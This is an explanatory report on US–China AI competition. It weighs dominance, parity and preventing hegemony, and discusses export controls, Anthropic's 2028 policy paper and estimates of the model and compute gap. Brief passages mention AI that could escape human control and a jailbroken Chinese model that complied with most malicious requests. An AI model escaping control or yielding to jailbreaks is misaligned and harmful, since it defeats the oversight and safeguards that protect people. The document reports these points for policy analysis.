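# Dominance, parity or preventing hegemony: what states and companies should aim for in AI competition

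## What are the three objectives, and what does each assume?

States and companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), sell it and write the rules for its use. The United States and China are the two strongest countries, and private companies, chiefly American ones such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do much of the most advanced work. Politicians and executives often speak of winning an AI race but rarely specify what the winner would gain. One possible aim is dominance, a lead over every rival so large that the leader can set terms and the others cannot soon catch up. Another is parity, a rough balance in which no rival can use AI to coerce or defeat the others. A government that cares less about who is ahead than about whether anyone can impose rules on the rest may instead aim to prevent hegemony.

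The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them with compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The AI stack is the series of layers that runs from chips through data centres, cloud services and models to the applications people use. Control of one layer can give power over the layers above it, because those layers depend on it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes an AI world with two poles, the United States and China. Middle powers such as the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some layer of the stack and so depend less on Washington and Beijing.

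### What each objective means

Dominance means having the power to set terms, which a lead alone may not bring. Analysts usually measure a lead by the months a rival needs to match the leader's best model, and a lead of a few months may bring only better products. The looser word "supremacy" blurs this difference. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI Supremacy*, complained that American policymakers lacked an explicit conception of the supremacy they were pursuing. Their own definition was having the greatest ability of any state to manage the whole chain from basic research, through commercial products and military uses, to geopolitics. A state could meet that definition by a narrow margin and still be unable to dictate terms. It could also lead on one measure and trail on another. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*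 counts five American races with China: races to innovate, to bring AI into security agencies, to bring it into the economy and to shape the world's AI ecosystem, and a race to the bottom.

How much rivals mind each other's progress depends on whether they care about absolute or relative gains. An absolute gain makes a state or company better off than it was before, and a relative gain improves its position compared with a rival's. Suppose two competing shopkeepers could share a delivery van, saving one of them £50 a week and the other £200. Both would gain, but the first may refuse because the second could spend the extra £150 on undercutting the first shop's prices. Similarly, new medicines from AI research could benefit every country, but a government that seeks dominance would still ask who had gained more.

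Countries can reach parity without identical capabilities, since one country's better models might offset another's faster use of AI in its factories and armed forces. Parity draws on the older idea of the balance of power, in which states prevent any one state from overpowering the rest, either by building up their own strength or by siding with the weaker against the stronger.

A cautious state, however, will want slightly more than a balance. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer sets out the reasoning of the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz assumed that states are the key actors, that no higher authority stands above them (a condition scholars call anarchy) and that their primary motive is survival. Each state will therefore aim to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, to improve its chances of surviving. Since two rivals cannot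 both be more powerful than each other, governments with no wish to rule anyone may still compete for a lead, and any arrangement for parity has to hold despite that incentive.

The choice of objective depends heavily on how dangerous it is to be second. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a state that can survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement need not match every weapon a rival builds, because it has time to see what the rival does. He gives the example of the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters held that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The debate on AI involves much the same disagreement. Parity is attractive to someone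 who thinks a country can fall some months behind and recover, while someone who thinks it cannot will want to be well ahead.

Preventing hegemony means stopping any single state, company or group from using AI to impose its rules on others, whoever is ahead. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) describes a hegemonic state as one that organises the international system around its own political, economic and strategic interests, as Sparta did in Greece before the Peloponnesian War. Similarly, the owner of a town's only market hall sets the fees, the opening hours and the list of permitted traders, and rarely needs to threaten anyone. Under this objective, large gaps in capability are acceptable as long as weaker parties can refuse the strongest one's terms. Open-weight models help because their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run and change the models without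 the developer's continuing consent.

This definition includes companies because some of them have resources that most states lack. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state's access to models and compute during a tax dispute. A government might therefore stop every foreign attempt at hegemony but still allow a domestic company to achieve it.

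There is also a respectable case for leaving a hegemon in place. In the theory Gilpin draws from the Greek historian Thucydides, a stable system has a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leader, and great wars come when a subordinate state's power grows disproportionately. Athens grew through trade and sea power, Sparta became alarmed, other cities chose sides, and eventually any gain for one bloc meant a loss for the other. A supporter of dominance can conclude that a secure lead keeps the peace, but an opponent can reply that a declining lead is the most dangerous condition of all, and that Thucydides expected rising challengers to recur in every age. Gilpin also limits the theory's scope, noting that most wars arise from distrust and escalation rather than from a contest over the whole international order.

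### One tool, several objectives

A policy alone doesn't show which objective is behind it. US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, for example, have expanded to chipmaking equipment and then to remote cloud computing, which gives foreign customers compute without any hardware crossing a border, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. In 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. These measures now cover most layers of the AI stack, and people support them for different reasons.

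In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic presents tighter export controls as part of how democracies could gain a "commanding lead" in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution. The company also wants action against Chinese use of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, and it writes of a limited opportunity to "lock in" the American lead. This aim is close to dominance. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* expects less from controls. It discusses the end of exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay below earlier US limits, and argues that restrictions can at best delay China. The delay is useful only if the United States uses it to develop talent and deploy infrastructure. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, David Feith stressed the importance of controls for preserving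 American technological, economic and security advantages, which could mean either a permanent lead or a temporary one.

A state could even restrict chip sales to preserve a balance, blocking those that might put a rival ahead of everyone else and resuming them once that danger had passed. When a government would lift its controls helps reveal its objective. A government that seeks permanent superiority has no end date in mind. One that wants a temporary lead should be able to say what it needs the extra time for, and one that wants a balance should relax the controls as its own lead grows.

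Opposite policies can also serve the same objective. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The reasoning was that the sales would earn revenue and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the country's lead. Supporters and opponents of the sales could both sincerely say that they wanted the United States to stay ahead.

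The objectives themselves differ more clearly in what they require of the technology:

| Objective | What counts as success | What must be true about AI | Typical tools | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The leader sets terms and no rival can soon catch up | A lead lasts and converts into power; the leader can control its own systems | Export controls, rapid building of compute, secrecy | Rivals catch up, or take desperate risks to avoid losing |
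| Parity | No rival can use AI to coerce or defeat another | Small gaps are survivable; rivals can judge each other's strength | Matching investment, deterrence, mutual limits | A misjudged gap sets off a new race |
| Preventing hegemony | No single state, company or group can impose its rules | Users can find alternatives, or coalitions and laws can restrain the strongest | Open-weight models, several suppliers, coalitions, checks on companies | Dangerous abilities spread, or a new hegemon replaces the old one |

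### How the objectives overlap

Governments mix these aims. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists among its core interests ensuring that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It also rejects global domination for the United States and promises to work with allies to maintain global and regional balances of power, so that no other nation becomes dominant enough to threaten American interests. A lead in AI can serve this second aim, because China cannot become the hegemon if the United States stays ahead.

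Foreign analysts read the strategy in opposite ways. *The new US National Security Strategy* (Gotkowska and Kohut, 2025), from a Polish research institute, says the United States is abandoning the pursuit of global dominance in favour of a balance of power. *Rethinking the 2025 White House National Security Strategy*, from TRENDS, a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, says the strategy emphasises sustaining military, economic and technological dominance. The strategy supports both readings. The White House disclaims domination, but it also insists on having the world's strongest economy, most advanced technologies and most capable military, and it does not say how large a lead would be enough. The policy amounts to a balance among other powers and an open-ended lead for the United States.

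A lead in AI that its owner regards as protection can look to others like the beginning of hegemony. This is an example of the security dilemma. As Jervis defines it, many of the measures that make one state safer also make others less safe. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a guard dog that can jump the fence gives them reason to worry.

Jervis's main historical case is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and isolate their colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British forces nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was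 indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies, whatever Britain's intentions.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Technology influences both conditions. With AI, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in its owner's software for repair can also find flaws in a rival's, and a data centre looks the same from the outside whichever task it runs. Promises of restraint help only a little, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis adds that the problem remains when a state becomes invulnerable by being stronger than most others, because it can then exploit them from a position of safety. Even if the American wish to prevent Chinese hegemony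 is sincere, Chinese, Indian or European officials would still have grounds to prepare for American hegemony.

### Two other ways of dividing the debate

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) sorts the same debate differently, asking how rivalry between the United States and China will determine the values that AI carries. In its model of "breakaway dominance", the first country to gain a decisive technical lead spreads its values as a by-product. This requires a breakthrough that the other country cannot soon match. Drexel doubts that either country will get one, since Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months. For comparison, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

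The "encoded values" model assumes that designers build moral and political preferences into technology and that those preferences spread with it. China requires AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", while the United States, in Drexel's view, has no comparably clear idea of what democratic AI should be for. The internet complicates this model, because American engineers designed it on libertarian principles, yet China turned its part of the network into a tool for surveillance and censorship. In the third model, "emergent control regimes", rivals develop shared rules over time out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. Drexel considers the three models compatible and wants American policymakers to give more attention to values and diplomacy.

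All of these are routes to American leadership. Drexel treats even arms control as partly a contest, in which the power that designs the rules gains an advantage. The scheme therefore helps in choosing among American tools, but it leaves little room for a country that wants parity or fears hegemony by either side.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they expect AI to do. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. On this view, a small lead keeps growing because AI does the research that produces more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The "extinction doctrine" largely shares this picture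 of rapid progress but holds that no one will be able to control the result. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many human tasks and may concentrate wealth severely, but it gives no country the means to prevail over all others.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts straddle these categories. The doctrines also do not match the three objectives one to one, because people who accept the same forecast can have different interests. An American official who accepts the dominance doctrine may want the United States to win, while a Brazilian official who accepts it, and whose country has no prospect of winning, has good reason to want nobody to win. The extinction doctrine undercuts the case for dominance for both countries, because the winner would lose control along with everyone else. If the replacement doctrine is right, coming second is uncomfortable but survivable,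 and parity becomes much easier to accept.

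## Why do the United States and some AI companies seek a lead?

The United States' pursuit of an open-ended lead began as a policy on chips. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, set it out in a September 2022 speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for certain key technologies, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Under such a rule, officials can let a rival buy older chips and raise the limit whenever better ones appear. Sullivan thought this was no longer safe. He said the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, on which many other technologies depend.

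By that standard, no lead is large enough. Sullivan also saw export controls as a way to weaken an adversary over time. He cited Russia, which had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment after the United States and its allies restricted technology sales in 2022.

### What counts as winning in Washington

President Trump widened the aim from chips to AI as a whole. His executive order of January 2025 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance, but sets no measure of dominance (Federal Register, 2025). The order revokes earlier AI policies that he regarded as barriers to innovation, so in practice its approach to winning was to free American companies to build faster.

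Six months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with a statement from Trump that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three senior officials compare the contest to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They want America's allies to build on American chips, models and applications, and they favour open-weight models partly because these could become global standards in some fields. At home, they see slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck.

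Seeking the most users is like a software company wanting its operating system on every computer. It is a different goal from having a model that is a year ahead.

By 2026 officials were talking more about the danger of losing. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that if China were to "pull away" on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this warning is a reason to prevent a large Chinese lead, which either parity or an American lead would do.

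On 29 September Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. An official who promises American leadership in superintelligence could now mean either machines that far exceed humans or more sales of chatbots.

The administration was willing to cooperate with China where this did not threaten its lead. Bessent sounded more conciliatory on 10 November, shortly before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, when he called for a relationship of "balance and reciprocity". He said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump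 was reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the channel in September, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Sullivan, now out of office, has become more careful in defining the purpose of a US lead. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that "this contest has no end date" and that the United States will have failed if it pulls ahead on some measure without making its own people safer or giving them more opportunity. He wants the country to be strong in production, military innovation and digital infrastructure, and to cooperate enough with China to avoid a race to the bottom. He still opposes relaxing controls on advanced chips, which he considers one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies have.

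### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic is more specific than the government about how far ahead the United States should be. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, the company argues for American models that are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, when it expects AI to have transformative effects. It divides the competition into four fronts:

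- intelligence, or which countries build the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or which countries make the best use of AI in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable through the economic disruption.

Anthropic ranks model intelligence first, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

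In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and its lead keeps growing. When an American company releases a major new model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies and state agencies adopt them quickly, the Chinese military uses them for hacking, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

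In the bad scenario, the gap between American and Chinese models would barely differ from the one Anthropic estimated in May 2026, when it put the best American systems at least several months ahead. Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", but Chinese models in the scenario remain slightly worse. Most of the harm comes from fast adoption and low prices, and a longer lead in models would not obviously prevent either. Anthropic answers that chips limit everything at once. If China could not obtain American chips for its own market, it would have fewer of its own to send abroad.

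Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and the company expects a continuing contest for advantage. It also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity", which would make little sense if either side could catch up at any time. The two views are compatible because Anthropic expects recursive self-improvement to favour whoever has the most compute for experiments. An early advantage could then keep growing without any final moment of victory.

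Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and deny key resources to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition. The 2028 paper keeps the coalition and the restrictions but drops the expectation that China will give up. Its more modest aims are favourable terms and better prospects for talks on safety.

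OpenAI makes a similar appeal to democracy without saying how long a lead should be. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian kind that would help repressive governments extend their power. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help other countries build data centres for what it called democratic AI, which it defined as including free competition and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The offer is mainly a plan for OpenAI to distribute AI globally.

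### What the companies stand to gain

These companies would profit from the policies they recommend. Anthropic asks the US government to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, stop them copying American models and promote American AI abroad. Each of these measures would hold back a competitor or enlarge Anthropic's market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements and industry papers. In one advertisement, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

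Amodei partly answered this in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. During a discussion of open-weight models, the interviewer remarked that Anthropic takes a margin on every paid request. Amodei replied that every model has to run on somebody's cloud, which brings a margin anyway, and that competition depends mostly on who has the strongest and most efficient model. This defends his views on open weights better than his views on China, since he also described DeepSeek as a new competitor near the frontier. In his favour, he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

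Commercial interests also point in different directions. Nvidia argues that restricting chip sales to China creates customers for Huawei, which is a convenient argument for a company that wants to sell chips to China. An interested party can still be right, so the case for a lead needs testing on its merits. Four arguments make up most of it:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The leader writes the rules | The country with the best AI gains the most users; its technology carries its standards and values to them | Democracies should lead so that their rules prevail |
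| The leader deters aggression | Better models soon become better weapons and cyber tools; a weaker rival will not risk a fight | The United States should be well ahead of China |
| The leader can afford caution | Safety work takes time; a developer with a close rival will not spend that time | The lead should be long enough to spend part of it on safety |
| An authoritarian leader would be worse | Some country will lead; AI makes repression easier; democracies are less likely to abuse it | An American lead is better than a Chinese one |

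### The leader writes the rules

Countries that import technology also import the standards built into it. According to Sullivan, the Chinese government offers developing countries a package of telecommunications hardware, cloud services, surveillance systems and cheap loans, with censorship and state control as the default settings. A government whose ministries depend on such a package will find it expensive to replace.

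The weaker premise is that the best models attract the most users. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl (2026) argues that leading in frontier models does not automatically mean leading in technical standards or in the use of AI in robots, factories and vehicles. He considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting text, summarising documents or running customer service chatbots, so buyers who need only these tasks may well choose on price. He expects an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, in which American companies lead in advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines.

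Anthropic replies that model capability is a primary driver of adoption. That is plausible for the hardest tasks, such as scientific research, but in Anthropic's second scenario cheaper Chinese systems win customers despite weaker models. Sullivan also observes that the international order after the Second World War succeeded because other countries chose to join it. He complains that the Trump administration seems to be stepping away from the bodies that write technical standards. Attractive prices, financing and diplomacy may do more than another six months' lead in models if the aim is to write the rules.

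### The leader deters aggression

The best evidence for this argument comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of even a few months helps defenders, who need time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

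The case for a lead is harder to make for conventional war. Amodei has argued that if China were ahead in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities such a lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last. A drone fleet needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and a higher benchmark score provides none of them. Bauschard suggests that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. The advantage would have to work outside the laboratory, defeat countermeasures, be available in quantity and last beyond the next model release.

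Sullivan's plans for deterring a war over Taiwan support the same conclusion, since they rely heavily on cheap, abundant drones, uncrewed boats and sensors. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, and wants democracies to keep enough strength to deter attacks. But deterrence requires only that an attack would fail or bring losses too great to justify it, and a country can achieve that at parity. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and so provoke the attack the lead was meant to deter.

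### The leader can afford caution

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If it were level with China, he said, Americans would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, with no time to spare. A country can widen its lead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for care, so Amodei prefers to slow the rival with export controls. In formal models of technology races, a lead can encourage caution under certain assumptions.

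A lead allows for more caution only if those ahead decide to use the extra time that way. The United States already has a lead, yet Trump has cited the need to preserve it as a reason for adding no new guardrails. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If those ahead are unwilling to give up any of their lead, a longer one will not make them more cautious.

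American companies also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China gives OpenAI no lead over Google. Amodei's solution is a single law that binds them all. Without such a law or an agreement among the companies, none of them can use the country's lead to slow down without risking falling behind the others. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for developers in democracies to slow down, though by no more than the length of their lead over China.

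Sullivan questions the trade-off between safety and speed. Organisations hesitate to adopt systems they do not trust, so he expects good safety testing to speed up the use of AI. To the extent that he is right, caution slows a country down less, and the country can be cautious with a smaller lead.

### An authoritarian leader would be worse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited what they can do. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. It cites the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, and notes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories near the frontier. It also doubts that Chinese laboratories pay enough attention to safety. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. DeepSeek's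 R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in US government tests that used a common jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

These are good reasons to fear Chinese dominance, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would do little to protect people inside China. In 2028 the Chinese government would still have models as good as the best of 2026 or 2027, which would be more than good enough to read messages and recognise faces. The lead would mainly protect people elsewhere, and parity might protect many of them too.

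The argument also assumes that the American government would use its power with restraint. Sullivan notes that the debate over whether the Pentagon may use language models to surveil US citizens shows that norms lag behind capabilities. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of taking its views on China on faith.

Bauschard's deeper objection is that Amodei warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control, but assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Amodei responds that American companies are carefully working to prevent a loss of control while Chinese projects are not, so his case for an American lead depends on that care being good enough.

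## How large is the American lead, and on which measures?

In late 2026 American models are clearly ahead of Chinese ones, and their lead has grown since the summer. The United States has an even larger advantage in compute. It is harder to tell which country is ahead in using AI, and China leads on some measures.

### Turning test scores into months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI measures the pace of progress by fitting a straight line through the scores of all the models that set a record on release. The line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.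 At that rate, a six-month lag equals about 7 points, and the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would be 14 to 28 points.

In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. It scored 157.3, compared with 162.5 for the American leader, Claude Fable 5. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, the gap of about 5 points equals four and a half months. The 90% ranges for the two scores just overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

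Another method is to check when American models first reached Kimi K3's score. GPT-5.3 Codex fell just short of it on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 four to five and a half months behind. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such a range is unavoidable because companies release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst must either pick the nearest American model above or below the Chinese one, or compare smooth trend lines. The blogger prefers trend lines, and Epoch's line gives a lag of about five months.

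These methods gave different results in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The American record had risen by more than 11 points in five months, about twice the usual pace, which left Kimi K3 almost 17 points behind. At the usual 14 points a year, China would need 14 months to reach 174, which is within Anthropic's target range. But American companies had reached Kimi K3's level only eight or nine months earlier, which is well short of the target. Both figures would be smaller if a Chinese company has released a better model since August.

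From 2023 to 2025, every record-holder on Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses its own set of benchmarks. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. The model's lag on Epoch's index is nearly the same. But Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on the index and came out only five months after the first American model to beat its score. Testing the best-known Chinese company's model can therefore make China look further behind than it is. More recently, the writer Dan Wang estimated a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November.

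### Why other reports disagree

Kimi K3 also prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), after it beat the best American models at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see, in tests by the evaluator Arena. But at hacking it performed significantly below the newest frontier models, according to the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

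Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6%, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored 3% below Claude Fable 5, a gap equivalent to four to five months. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 8% even though the models were the same.

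Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Some of the increase may come from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must carry out by itself. Chinese models do worse on both. But the gap grew by 6 points in little more than a month, when the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

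These comparisons use only models that outsiders can test. Epoch's list of record scores, for example, has no entry for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Companies in both countries may have stronger models in their laboratories, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. A single score also doesn't show how reliable a model is over hours of work. In June, Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026) described this reliability as the main difference, because Chinese models were close to Western ones on short tasks but more likely to lose track of information during long ones.

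### Compute

The United States received about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch bases this estimate on customs records. Researchers can follow shipments from Taiwan because nearly all advanced AI chips go there to be packaged, or assembled into usable components. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker types. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

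Customs records can mislead because they show where a chip was delivered, not who uses it. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, and chips that Huawei makes for customers in China never cross a border.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 cites more dramatic figures. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It measures output in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Each percentage compares only these two companies' output in a single year. It may overstate the American lead, because China has other sources of chips and Nvidia sells to many countries, or understate it, because it leaves out the chips that Google and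 Amazon design. The paper also cites a study that estimates the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives a somewhat lower estimate.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bogaart and colleagues | Compute delivered to each country since 2022 | About 7 to 1 |
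| Freedom Frequency | Each country's compute capacity | About 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | Each country's AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Access to compute if the US tightens its restrictions | About 11 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 |

For the two countries as a whole, seven or nine to one is the better guide. The amount of new AI compute added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a country adding a seventh as much as the United States would need just over two years to reach the current American rate. China is therefore further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic attributes the difference to distillation and gaps in export controls, whose effects a later section examines. Bloomberg Intelligence points to efficiency, since Chinese companies accept slightly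 weaker models to use less compute.

A national total also overstates what any one company can use. Suppose the United States has seven times China's compute but splits it equally among four competitors, while China pools all of its own. Each American company would then have only 1.75 times as much compute as the Chinese pool. Parrack considers the possibility of such pooling, but Chinese compute is currently divided too. Huxiu's December article cites a calculation that one leading American developer has over 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

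Spending plans suggest that the compute gap will not close soon. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Chinese start-ups have far less money. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) put the 2025 revenue of the model's developer, Z.ai, at $105 million.

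### Use at home and abroad

Domestic adoption is harder to compare. China's most popular chatbot, Doubao, had 155 million weekly users by June, according to Huxiu, or about one in nine people in the country. That figure is little evidence of how well factories and hospitals use AI. Stanford's index puts the United States ahead in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and China ahead in robots. It also reports that robots succeed at only 12% of some real-world tasks, so China's lead in robots does not yet mean it has more useful AI in the physical world.

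The size of the American lead abroad depends on which users are counted. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, while ChatGPT was far ahead among consumers worldwide. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since a company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or never run it at all. Anthropic says businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Huxiu predicted in a June article that Chinese companies would need another two to four years to win steady business from large firms worldwide, partly because of political barriers and a lack of trust.

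Open-weight models can attract customers without being the best. Epoch AI found that since January they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and some customers will accept that in return for running a model on their own computers. Price is a less secure advantage. In July, Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's text tests. But in Artificial Analysis's December tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

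### Are the two countries in the same race?

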